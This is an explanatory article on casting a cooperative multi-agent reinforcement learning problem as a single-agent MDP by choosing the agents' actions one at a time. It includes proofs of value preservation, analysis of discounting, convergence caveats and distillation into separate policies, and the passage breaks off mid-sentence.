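# Solving a cooperative multi-agent problem as a single-agent Markov decision process

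## What is the difference between a team's decision problem and a single agent's?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn from experience how to earn a shared reward. Applications include sensor networks, traffic lights and robots that move in formation. The agents act at the same time and the reward depends on all their actions together, so an agent cannot judge its own action without some idea of what its teammates are doing. We can instead treat the whole team as a single decision maker that chooses the agents' actions one after another. The problem then becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent's choices over time, and methods with proven guarantees for single agents carry over to the team. However, the resulting policy is for an imaginary decision maker, and whether real agents can follow it depends on what each of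 them knows when it acts.

### One agent

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. At each step the agent sees the current state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It receives the reward $r(s,a)$, and the process moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action but not on earlier ones. The discount factor is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1.

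A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy names one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. The value of a policy in a state is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy forever:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

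The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ answers a slightly different question: how much the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy from the next step on. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates the two quantities with an agent in a corridor of three cells, left, middle and right. Each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, after which nothing more happens, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Under the policy "always go right", the value $v$ of the middle cell satisfies $v = 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times v$, because one attempt in five fails and the agent must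 try again. So $v$ is about 0.98. The value of the left-hand cell is about 0.86, which is lower because the reward is further away. The action value of stepping left from the middle cell, and then always going right, is about 0.79, so one wrong step reduces the agent's expected return by about 0.18.

An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as that of every other policy in every state. For an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, such a policy always exists, and it can be deterministic. This isn't obvious, because one policy might do better from some states and another from the rest, with no policy at least as good as both in every state. Feinberg and He (2026), in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, treat the existence of an optimal policy as well known, and the lecture notes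 *MDP Basics* present it as part of the fundamental theorem of the subject.

The reasoning is short. The best achievable value $V^{*}$ has to satisfy

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s')\Big].$$

Suppose someone guesses a value for every state and puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the equation. For any two sets of guesses, this step shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Repeating the step therefore drives every set of guesses towards the same answer, which is the equation's only solution. An agent that picks a maximising action in each state then achieves $V^{*}$ everywhere. Randomising cannot improve on this, because an average of action values is never larger than the largest of them.

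### Several agents with one reward

The multi-agent MDP, or MMDP, goes back to *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996), which describes it as a cooperative game whose players share the same utility function. In an MMDP, $n$ agents all see the state $s$ and act at once. Their choices form a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$. The next state and the reward $r(s,\mathbf{a})$, which is the same for every agent, both depend on the whole joint action. A joint policy gives a probability to each joint action in each state. For simplicity, we assume that every agent has the same set of actions $A$.

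A central controller that sees the state and tells every agent what to do faces an ordinary single-agent MDP with states $S$ and actions $A^n$. The controller can treat each joint action as a single action, because it produces one reward and leads to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the joint action, which is all an MDP requires. Guestrin, Koller and Parr (2001), in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, start from this view of the team as one large MDP. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2022), in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*, conversely describe an MMDP as an MDP in which $N$ agents divide the selection of the action among themselves.

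Everything true of finite discounted MDPs is therefore true of the controller's problem. In particular there is a deterministic joint policy that no other joint policy beats in any state. Two assumptions carry the argument. The agents share one reward, so there is a single quantity to maximise, and they share one view of the state, so the controller knows nothing that the agents don't. (Agents that see different things face a much harder problem, which needs a different construction.)

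A single controller for $n$ agents with $|A|$ actions each must choose from $|A|^n$ joint actions. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and ten such agents have $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625. A controller that keeps a table of action values needs an entry for every joint action in every state, and to act well it must find the largest value for the current state. Listing the ten agents' actions separately would take only fifty entries per state. The number of possible policies grows even faster. With only two states, the ten agents have about 95 trillion deterministic joint policies. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) gives this exponential growth as the reason fully centralised methods scale worse than the alternatives.

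### A game with nine outcomes

*Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) includes a small game that shows what changes when the agents have to choose for themselves. Two agents simultaneously pick action 0, 1 or 2. They receive the reward in the corresponding cell, and the game ends.

| | Agent 2 picks 0 | Agent 2 picks 1 | Agent 2 picks 2 |
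|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks 0** | 10 | −30 | −30 |
| **Agent 1 picks 1** | −30 | 5 | −30 |
| **Agent 1 picks 2** | −30 | −30 | 1 |

If both agents choose the same action, the reward is 10, 5 or 1, depending on the action. Any mismatch brings a penalty of 30. A central controller only has to pick the joint action with the highest reward out of nine, so it tells both agents to play 0.

This is an MMDP with a single state and a single step, but longer problems have a table of the same kind at each state. Each cell holds the optimal action value of a joint action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The table defines a one-step game with a common payoff, which Garrido-Merchán calls the stage game at that state. Boutilier likewise breaks the sequential problem down so that agents can learn to coordinate one state at a time.

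### Three ways of carrying out a policy

How much of the controller's solution survives in practice depends on how the agents communicate when they act.

Under central command, one controller picks the joint action and each agent carries out its part. The controller can use any joint policy, but it needs fast, reliable communication with every agent at every step.

Agents can also share their choices before acting. Agent 1 chooses an action and tells the others, agent 2 chooses knowing agent 1's action, and so on until every agent has chosen. They then all act at the same time. Each agent needs a rule that depends on the state and on the actions chosen by the agents before it. A set of such rules is called a coordination policy.

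Alternatively, each agent can follow its own policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ without being told what the others have picked. Such separate policies are usually called decentralised in the literature. If the agents randomise, they do so independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product $\pi_1(a_1 \mid s) \times \dots \times \pi_n(a_n \mid s)$.

That product restricts which joint policies the team can play. Suppose the team in the game above wants to play (0, 0) half the time and (1, 1) the other half. A controller can toss one coin and give both agents the matching order, for an average reward of 7.5. The agents can get the same average without a controller if agent 1 tosses the coin and announces its action, and agent 2 copies it. No pair of separate policies can reproduce this mixture. If each agent tosses its own coin, the coins disagree half the time, each disagreement gives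 a reward of −30, and the average reward falls to −11.25.

A team has no reason to want that mixture when (0, 0) gives a reward of 10 every time. If the joint policy is deterministic, the restriction does no harm, because each agent can look up the joint action for the current state and play its own part. Amato calls this step trivial for an MMDP, which is true provided that the agents agree on which joint action to look up when several are equally good. But a team that is still learning usually has to randomise to find out what its actions do.

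Most current work trains agents under one of these arrangements and deploys them under another. In centralised training with decentralised execution, agents may learn using information about the whole team, such as the full state, the other agents' policies or a joint estimate of value, but after training each agent acts on its own input. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) ranks this as the dominant model of coordination in research and applications, and recommends it for autonomous vehicles and groups of drones. Training still requires central infrastructure, which may not be possible under privacy rules or in a fully distributed system.

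The idea is older than reinforcement learning. Amato traces it to work on team decisions in the 1950s and 1960s, in which researchers derived a solution for the whole team and then gave each member its part. The idea has no agreed formal definition, and methods that go by the name vary widely. Some add a little shared information to agents that otherwise learn separately. Others, including those that solve the problem as a single-agent MDP, learn a policy for the whole team and then split it among the agents.

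### When no agent can improve alone

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy, made up of separate policies, that no single agent can improve by changing only its own part. Write $J(\pi)$ for the team's expected discounted reward and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. The condition is

$$J(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$. In general each agent would have its own $J$, but with a shared reward there is only one.

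The game above has three equilibria in which neither agent randomises: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), with rewards of 10, 5 and 1. Take the worst of them. If both agents play 2 and agent 1 switches to 0, the reward drops from 1 to −30, and the same happens if agent 2 switches instead. Both would gain 9 by moving to 0 together, but neither can make that move alone. The six mismatched cells are not equilibria, because either agent can repair the mismatch by copying the other. (Agents that randomise have four further equilibria here, all with a negative average reward.)

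When the reward is shared, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium because no agent can raise the reward above its maximum. Garrido-Merchán proves that, for a single agent, a policy is optimal if and only if it is a best response in every state. With two or more agents, an equilibrium may not be optimal. At (2, 2), neither agent can raise the reward by changing only its own action, yet they receive a tenth of the maximum. The controller can go from (2, 2) to (0, 0) with a single change of action.

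## How is a joint choice rewritten as a sequence of single choices, and why is no value lost?

A controller that picks whole joint actions can leave (2, 2) in one move, but it has to search a list that grows exponentially with the number of agents. It can avoid this search by choosing the joint action one agent at a time. It picks an action for agent 1, then an action for agent 2 that takes the first choice into account, and so on. Once every agent has an action, they all act together as before. Ye and colleagues give a procedure that turns any MMDP $M$ into a single-agent MDP whose decision maker works in this way, called the sequential MDP and written $\Gamma(M)$.

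### The construction

Each state of $\Gamma(M)$ has the form $(s, a_1, \dots, a_k)$ with $0 \le k \le n-1$, where $s$ is a real state of $M$ and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the actions already chosen for agents 1 to $k$. When $k = 0$, no agent has an action yet and the state is just $s$. No state lists all $n$ actions, because the last agent's choice takes the team straight to its next real state.

In every state, the decision maker picks one action from $A$, the action set of a single agent. If $k < n-1$, choosing $a_{k+1}$ leads with certainty to the state $(s, a_1, \dots, a_{k+1})$ and gives zero reward. If $k = n-1$, choosing $a_n$ completes the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The decision maker then receives the reward $r(s,\mathbf{a})$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})$, as in $M$.

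Each choice is one micro-step, and $n$ micro-steps make one real step. The discount factor of $\Gamma(M)$ is $\gamma^{1/n}$, so that $n$ micro-steps together discount by $\gamma$. With two agents and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about 0.949. For a team of three, real step $t$ looks like this:

| Micro-step | State | Choice | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3t$ | $s$ | $a_1$ | 0 | $(s, a_1)$ |
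| $3t+1$ | $(s, a_1)$ | $a_2$ | 0 | $(s, a_1, a_2)$ |
| $3t+2$ | $(s, a_1, a_2)$ | $a_3$ | $r(s, a_1, a_2, a_3)$ | $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2, a_3)$ |

The state must include the list of earlier choices. If it recorded only $s$ and whose turn it is, agent 2's action 0 in the game with nine outcomes would sometimes earn 10 and sometimes −30, depending on an earlier choice that the state leaves out, and the process would not be an MDP. With the list included, the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves the same property for a single agent that chooses from a large action set through a series of small choices. In its simplest example, an agent with four actions makes two binary choices instead, and each state becomes three.

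The idea is older than both papers. Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same intermediate states for a team that minimises cost over a fixed number of stages, and credits the reformulation to an earlier book on neuro-dynamic programming by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. Bertsekas describes a trade-off in which the decision maker has fewer actions to compare at each choice but more states to handle. In one example, a team of spiders chases a fly across a grid. Each spider has up to five moves, so $m$ spiders have about $5^m$ joint moves, but the decision maker compares at most five moves at a time. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (2026) makes the same trade-off to reduce the computation needed to find a control policy.

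*An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems* (Aso-Mollar and Onaindia, 2025) describes the decision maker as a supervisor who assigns actions to the agents one at a time but doesn't act itself. Each state has a slot for every agent, with a dash in the empty slots. Aso-Mollar and Onaindia assume, as Ye and colleagues do, that all agents have the same actions, but the construction doesn't depend on this. Bertsekas lets each agent have its own options in each state, and notes that some combinations may be ruled out. For example, if two robots must not enter the same cell, we can remove the first robot's cell from the second robot's options.

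### The game, one choice at a time

In the game with nine outcomes, matching actions earn 10, 5 or 1 and any mismatch costs 30. Its sequential version has a starting state and three intermediate states, one for each choice that agent 1 can make. (It also needs a final state in which nothing more happens.)

We can solve the sequence backwards, starting with agent 2's choice. If agent 1 has picked 0, agent 2 can earn 10, −30 or −30, so its best reply is 0. If agent 1 has picked 1, the best reply is 1, which earns 5. If agent 1 has picked 2, the best reply is 2, which earns 1. Agent 1's three actions are therefore worth 10, 5 and 1 if agent 2 gives its best reply, so the decision maker picks 0 for agent 1. The penalties no longer lower the value of any of agent 1's actions, because agent 2's best reply avoids them.

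Strictly, the reward arrives one micro-step after agent 1's choice, so $\Gamma(M)$ discounts it once. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three values are about 9.49, 4.74 and 0.95. Discounting shrinks all three by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

Single-agent methods can also escape from a bad starting policy here. Policy iteration repeatedly computes the value of the current policy, then switches to the best action in every state according to those values. Suppose the policy starts by choosing 2 in every state. In the first round, agent 2 switches to answering 0 with 0 and 1 with 1. Agent 1 still picks 2, because its other actions were worth −30 under agent 2's old replies. In the second round, the values reflect agent 2's new replies, so agent 1 switches to 0 and the team plays (0, 0). Matsunaga, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, work through the same two rounds in a game where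 matching actions earn 5, 10 or 20 and mismatches cost 20.

The first round changes only the replies to choices that agent 1 never makes, so it doesn't raise the team's reward, but the second round depends on those changes. A method that keeps only one action per agent in each real state discards these replies, so it can stay stuck even if the agents take turns.

Bertsekas's multiagent rollout is a method of this kind. It starts from a base policy and lets each agent in turn pick its best action, assuming the agents after it will follow the base policy. If the base policy is (2, 2), agent 1 compares −30, −30 and 1 and keeps action 2. Agent 2 makes the same comparison and also keeps action 2. Bertsekas proves that the method never does worse than the base policy, but notes that it cannot improve a policy in which each agent's action is already the best response to the others. With a shared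 reward, such a policy is a Nash equilibrium. Bertsekas expects such base policies to be unlikely in practice. To guarantee the best joint policy, we have to solve $\Gamma(M)$ in full, including the intermediate states that the current policy never visits.

### Why any order of agents will do

The agents in an MMDP have no natural order, so it would be awkward if the result depended on who goes first. It doesn't, because the largest value in a table is the same whether we search the whole table at once, row by row or column by column. For two agents,

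$$\max_{a_1,a_2} Q^{*}(s,a_1,a_2) = \max_{a_1}\max_{a_2} Q^{*}(s,a_1,a_2) = \max_{a_2}\max_{a_1} Q^{*}(s,a_1,a_2),$$

where $Q^{*}$ is the optimal action value of a joint action in $M$. To see why, let $(a_1^{*}, a_2^{*})$ be a best joint action. If agent 1 picks $a_1^{*}$, agent 2's best reply is at least as good as $a_2^{*}$, so choosing in sequence does at least as well as choosing jointly. It cannot do better, because every sequence of choices ends in some joint action. The same argument works for any number of agents in any order.

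The order can change from one real step to the next. Bertsekas suggests, for instance, that the spiders closest to a fly might choose first. When several joint actions are equally good, the order may affect which one the team chooses, but not how much reward it gets.

This independence relies on the shared reward. In rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who sees the other's choice first can always win. In a cooperative team, later agents use what they know to increase the shared reward, so earlier agents lose nothing by revealing their choices.

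### Turning the policy into rules for the agents

A policy for $\Gamma(M)$ belongs to an imaginary decision maker, but we can read it as a coordination policy for the real agents. Ye and colleagues write agent $i$'s rule as $\pi_i(a_i \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$, the probability that it picks $a_i$ in state $s$ after the choices of agents 1 to $i-1$. If $\pi$ is a policy for $\Gamma(M)$, the matching rules are

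$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}) = \pi\big(a_i \mid (s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\big).$$

The two sides of the equation differ only in how we interpret the earlier choices. On the right, these choices are part of a state that one decision maker sees; on the left, they are information that agent $i$ receives. We can use the equation in either direction, so each policy for $\Gamma(M)$ corresponds to exactly one coordination policy, and vice versa.

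Coordination policies can produce every joint policy, including those in which the agents' random choices depend on each other. This follows from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of several events is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid s) = \pi(a_1 \mid s)\,\pi(a_2 \mid s,a_1)\cdots\pi(a_n \mid s,a_1,\dots,a_{n-1}).$$

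Each factor on the right is the rule for one agent. We can therefore compute the conditional probabilities of any joint policy and use them as the agents' rules. If a sequence of earlier choices has probability zero, the conditional probability after it is undefined, but we can choose any rule for that case because the team never uses it.

For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether the agents play (0, 0) or (1, 1). Agent 1 chooses 0 or 1 by the toss, and agent 2 copies that choice. Agent 2's reply to a 2 can be anything, because agent 1 never chooses 2. Separate policies are a coordination policy in which every agent ignores the choices before it. The factor $\pi(a_2 \mid s, a_1)$ then becomes $\pi_2(a_2 \mid s)$, so agent 2 can no longer copy agent 1.

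We can also count the numbers that each kind of policy leaves free. A joint policy for this game has nine probabilities that add up to 1, so eight of them are free. A coordination policy has two free numbers for agent 1 and two for each of agent 2's three replies, which again makes eight. Two separate policies have only four. In general, a coordination policy has

$$(|A|-1)\big(1 + |A| + \dots + |A|^{n-1}\big) = |A|^n - 1$$

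free numbers in each state of $M$, exactly as many as a joint policy. Separate policies have only $n(|A|-1)$.

The difference disappears when the policy is deterministic. Bertsekas notes that if agent 1's action follows from the state alone, agent 2 can work it out without being told, and so can every later agent. A deterministic coordination policy is therefore equivalent to an ordinary deterministic joint policy, which is why it can later be turned into separate policies, a step known as distillation.

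### Why the team's value is preserved

Let $J_M(\pi^c)$ be the team's expected discounted reward in $M$ under a coordination policy $\pi^c$, and let $J_\Gamma(\pi)$ be the decision maker's expected discounted reward in $\Gamma(M)$ under the matching policy $\pi$. Both processes start from the same real state, or from the same distribution over real states. The value theorem of Ye and colleagues is

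$$J_M(\pi^c) = \gamma^{(1-n)/n}\, J_\Gamma(\pi).$$

The proof compares when each reward arrives in the two processes. Under matching policies, each joint action has the same probability in both, and so does each next real state once the joint action is complete. So any sequence of real states and joint actions $s_0, \mathbf{a}_0, s_1, \mathbf{a}_1, \dots$ is equally likely in $M$ and in $\Gamma(M)$ and brings the same rewards in the same order. Only the discounting of those rewards differs.

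Real step $t$ takes up micro-steps $nt$ to $nt+n-1$. Its first $n-1$ micro-steps earn nothing, and the reward $r(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)$ arrives at the last one. The decision maker therefore multiplies it by

$$\big(\gamma^{1/n}\big)^{nt+n-1} = \gamma^{t}\,\gamma^{(n-1)/n}.$$

The factor $\gamma^t$ is the discount that the reward has in $M$. The other factor is the same for every reward, so we can take it out of the sum:

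$$J_\Gamma(\pi) = \gamma^{(n-1)/n}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\right] = \gamma^{(n-1)/n} J_M(\pi^c).$$

Dividing both sides by $\gamma^{(n-1)/n}$ gives the theorem.

The main text of Ye and colleagues' paper reverses this relation, giving $J_\Gamma$ as $\gamma^{(1-n)/n}$ times $J_M$, but the appendix has it right. The nine-outcome game shows the error. With $n = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, playing (0, 0) is worth 10 in $M$. In $\Gamma(M)$ the reward arrives one micro-step later, so it is worth $10 \times \sqrt{0.9}$, or about 9.49. Multiplying this by $\gamma^{(1-n)/n}$, which is about 1.054, gives back 10. The relation in the main text would instead make the value in $\Gamma(M)$ about 10.54, which is more than any reward in the game.

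The mistake does not affect the rest of the argument, because the constant is positive and the same for all policies either way. If one policy has a higher value than another in $\Gamma(M)$, its matching coordination policy therefore has a higher value than the other's in $M$. So an optimal policy for $\Gamma(M)$ gives the team an optimal coordination policy. No joint policy can do better, since every joint policy has a coordination policy that produces it.

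Matsunaga and colleagues independently prove the same relation and extend it to the intermediate states. When it is agent $i$'s turn, the value in $\Gamma(M)$ is $\gamma^{(n-i)/n}$ times the team's value in $M$, given the actions already chosen. For agent 1 the factor is $\gamma^{(n-1)/n}$, which gives the theorem with the constant moved to the other side. For the last agent the factor is 1, because the reward follows immediately.

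With these constants we can check that the optimality equation of $\Gamma(M)$ contains that of $M$. Write $W^{*}$ for the optimal values in $\Gamma(M)$. When only the last agent is waiting,

$$W^{*}(s,a_1,\dots,a_{n-1}) = \max_{a_n}\Big[r(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma^{1/n}\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})\,W^{*}(s')\Big].$$

At the next real state, $W^{*}(s')$ equals $\gamma^{(n-1)/n}V^{*}(s')$. The two powers of $\gamma$ multiply to $\gamma$, so the expression in brackets is the optimal action value $Q^{*}(s,\mathbf{a})$ in $M$. The earlier choices then maximize over the remaining agents' actions one at a time, which, as already shown, is the same as maximizing over the whole joint action.

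### What happens to a small error

Learning methods usually stop a little short of the optimum. Suppose a policy's value in $\Gamma(M)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. The value theorem applies both to this policy and to an optimal one, so we can subtract one equation from the other:

$$J_M^{*} - J_M(\pi^c) = \gamma^{-(n-1)/n}\big(J_\Gamma^{*} - J_\Gamma(\pi)\big) \le \gamma^{-(n-1)/n}\,\varepsilon \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

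The last step holds because $(n-1)/n$ is less than 1 and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the team's loss is at most about $1.05\varepsilon$ for two agents and $1.09\varepsilon$ for five, and it never exceeds $1.12\varepsilon$ for a team of any size.

This small increase is only a change of scale. In the nine-outcome game, choosing (1, 1) loses about 4.74 in $\Gamma(M)$ and 5 in $M$, which is half of the best possible value in each. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* likewise proves that a near-optimal policy for its sequential process is near-optimal in the original one.

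The bound becomes useless as $\gamma$ approaches 0, and at $\gamma = 0$ the construction fails. The discount factor $\gamma^{1/n}$ is then also 0, so a reward that arrives after the first micro-step is worth nothing, and agent 1 has no reason to prefer one action to another. A one-step game needs no discounting, but to solve it this way we should still give it a positive $\gamma$.

### How the discount can go wrong

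Applying the original $\gamma$ at every micro-step, instead of $\gamma^{1/n}$, is an easy mistake. It discounts a reward one real step away once for each of the $n$ agents, so the effective discount for a real step is $\gamma^n$.

*ACE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an update rule of this kind. While some agents have yet to choose, the value of a state is $\gamma$ times the best value the next agent can reach. After the last agent has chosen, the rule adds the reward and multiplies the value of what follows by $\gamma$ again. The rule therefore applies $\gamma$ $n$ times for each joint action of $n$ agents. Aso-Mollar and Onaindia's sequential MDP doesn't specify a discount, so anyone who implements it has to choose one and could make the same mistake.

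Applying the discount at every micro-step can change what the team does. Suppose five agents with $\gamma = 0.9$ can collect a reward of 1 now or 1.5 one real step later. In the original problem, the later reward is worth $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$, so they should wait. If we apply 0.9 at every micro-step, the effective discount per real step is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. The later reward is then worth only about 0.89 times as much as the immediate one, so the team doesn't wait. The table shows the values just before agent 1 chooses.

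| Discounting | Reward of 1 now | Reward of 1.5 one real step later | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMDP, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1 | 1.35 | Wait |
| $\gamma^{1/5}$ at every micro-step | 0.92 | 1.24 | Wait |
| $\gamma$ at every micro-step | 0.66 | 0.58 | Take 1 now |
| $\gamma$ at the real step only | 1 | 1.35 | Wait |

An algorithm that uses the wrong discount may still find an optimal policy, but for a team that discounts future rewards more heavily than the original. The effect grows with the number of agents. For ten agents the effective discount is about 0.35, so a reward one real step away would have to be nearly three times as large as an immediate one to be worth waiting for. Teams of different sizes would also have different objectives under such a rule, which affects any comparison between them.

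If an agent makes $d$ small decisions for each original action, each decision should discount by $\gamma^{1/d}$ so that all $d$ together discount by $\gamma$. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets its discount on the same principle.

Another remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to discount only when the team acts. The first $n-1$ micro-steps then have a discount of 1, and the last has a discount of $\gamma$. Every reward gets the same discount as in $M$, so $J_\Gamma(\pi) = J_M(\pi^c)$. In the nine-outcome game, agent 1's actions are worth exactly 10, 5 and 1. This version also works at $\gamma = 0$.

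The disadvantage of discounting only at the real step is that $\Gamma(M)$ no longer has a single discount factor below 1, which standard software and many proofs assume. With $\gamma^{1/n}$ throughout, each update of the optimality equation multiplies the largest difference between two sets of guessed values by at most $\gamma^{1/n}$. With discounting only at the real step, a single update may not shrink this difference at all. However, any $n$ updates in a row include one real step for every state, so together they multiply the difference by at most $\gamma$, and the equation still has only one solution. The two versions have the same optimal policies because their values at each agent's turn differ only by a positive constant factor.

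### Which guarantees carry over

Ye and colleagues conclude from the value theorem that if a single-agent algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy for an MDP, we can run it on $\Gamma(M)$ and convert the result into an optimal policy for the team. They don't need a new proof for each algorithm, because $\Gamma(M)$ is itself an MDP. Their examples of such algorithms are tabular Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, and the policy gradient method with a softmax policy.

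However, these guarantees depend on conditions that must hold in $\Gamma(M)$, and it isn't enough for them to hold in $M$. One example is a guarantee for policy gradient methods, which adjust the numbers that define a policy in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. A softmax policy has one such number $\theta(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta(s,a)}$. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that, with exact gradients, the gap between the policy's value and the optimum shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of updates. They assume that the start distribution gives every state a positive probability.

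In $\Gamma(M)$, the condition also applies to the intermediate states, in which only part of the joint action has been chosen. Episodes never start in these states, so the condition fails even if the team can start in every state of $M$. In the nine-outcome game, for example, every episode starts before agent 1's choice, so the three states in which agent 2 is about to reply have a starting probability of zero.

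Mei and colleagues show why this matters with a counterexample in which every state leads only back to itself. The gradient for a state is proportional to how often the policy visits it, so the policy never improves in a state where training never starts. A softmax policy can still reach the intermediate states of $\Gamma(M)$, since it gives every action some probability, but visits to them can become very rare. While agent 2 still replies badly to a 0, training pushes agent 1 away from 0, so agent 2 gets less and less practice at replying to it. The convergence proof does not cover this case. Mei and colleagues leave open whether their condition is necessary for unichain MDPs, in which every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states.

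In a simulator, we can meet the condition by starting some training episodes partway through a joint choice, with random actions for the first few agents, and letting the policy choose the remaining agents' actions. The convergence theorem allows training episodes to start from a different distribution than the one we use to judge the policy, so starting episodes this way doesn't change the team's objective.

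The other settings of the theorem also have to match $\Gamma(M)$. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, which we can arrange by rescaling. Each update must have size $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the MDP that the algorithm runs on. If $M$ has two agents and a discount factor of 0.9, then $\Gamma(M)$ has a discount factor of about 0.949, and the update size drops from 0.000125 to about 0.000017.

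A method that is guaranteed to reach the optimum eventually can still take a very long time to do so. Mei and colleagues tested their method on a single choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

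Q-learning's guarantee requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state. In $\Gamma(M)$, this includes every action of the last agent in every intermediate state, so the team must still try every joint action in every state of $M$, even though the decision maker compares only one agent's actions at a time.

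## How can each agent then act alone without losing value?

In a coordination policy, agent 3's rule depends on what agents 1 and 2 have chosen. Deployed agents often lack the time or a channel to communicate these choices. But if they all see the same state and use the same policy, each can work out its teammates' choices.

### Being told and working it out

An agent can know a teammate's action either because the teammate communicates it or because the agent computes it from the shared state with its own copy of the policy.

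In Bertsekas's multiagent rollout, agents tell each other which actions they have chosen, so the last agent can't start until all the others have finished. Ye and colleagues instead have each agent compute what the others will do. They argue that in an MMDP every agent sees everything, so it knows what its allies will do and can evaluate the coordination policy locally. But besides seeing the state, agent 2 must know agent 1's rule for choosing actions, and that rule must lead to a single action. If agent 1 chooses randomly and in private, agent 2 can compute the probability of each action but not which one agent 1 will take.

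Agent 2 must also use the rule that agent 1 really follows. A two-by-two game from the appendix of Ye and colleagues' paper illustrates the danger:

| | Agent 2 picks 0 | Agent 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks 0** | −20 | 10 |
| **Agent 1 picks 1** | 10 | 9 |

Suppose the team's base policy is to play (1, 1), which earns 9, and the team tries to improve on it by multiagent rollout. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 will play 1, so it switches to 0. If agent 2 knows about the switch, it stays with 1 and the team earns 10. But if both agents choose at the same time and use the base policy to predict each other, agent 2 expects agent 1 to play 1 and also switches to 0. The team then plays (0, 0) and gets −20. Rollout is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the base policy when agents rely on these outdated predictions instead of telling each other their choices.

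*Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* calls the policy used for such predictions a signaling policy. Without messages, the agents' performance depends on how much coordination the problem needs and how accurate the signaling policy is. *Multiagent Rollout and Policy Iteration for POMDP* (2020) describes several versions for robots that share an estimate of the state but cannot announce their choices. In the simplest, each robot uses the base policy to predict all the others' choices. In another, each robot uses a neural network that imitates the one-at-a-time choices to predict the robots earlier in the order, and the base policy to predict the later ones. As a compromise, nearby robots can exchange their choices and predict everyone else's. ACPO, the method of Matsunaga and colleagues, also gives agents beliefs about their teammates' actions. Distillation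 avoids prediction errors because every agent uses the finished policy itself.

### From a coordination policy to separate policies

Ye and colleagues' procedure first makes the coordination policy deterministic. For every state and every list of earlier choices, it keeps only the most likely action of the next agent:

$$\mu_k(s,a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}) = \arg\max_{a_k}\, \pi_k(a_k \mid s,a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}).$$

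If several actions are equally likely, the procedure picks any one of them. It then starts from the state and follows the chain of choices:

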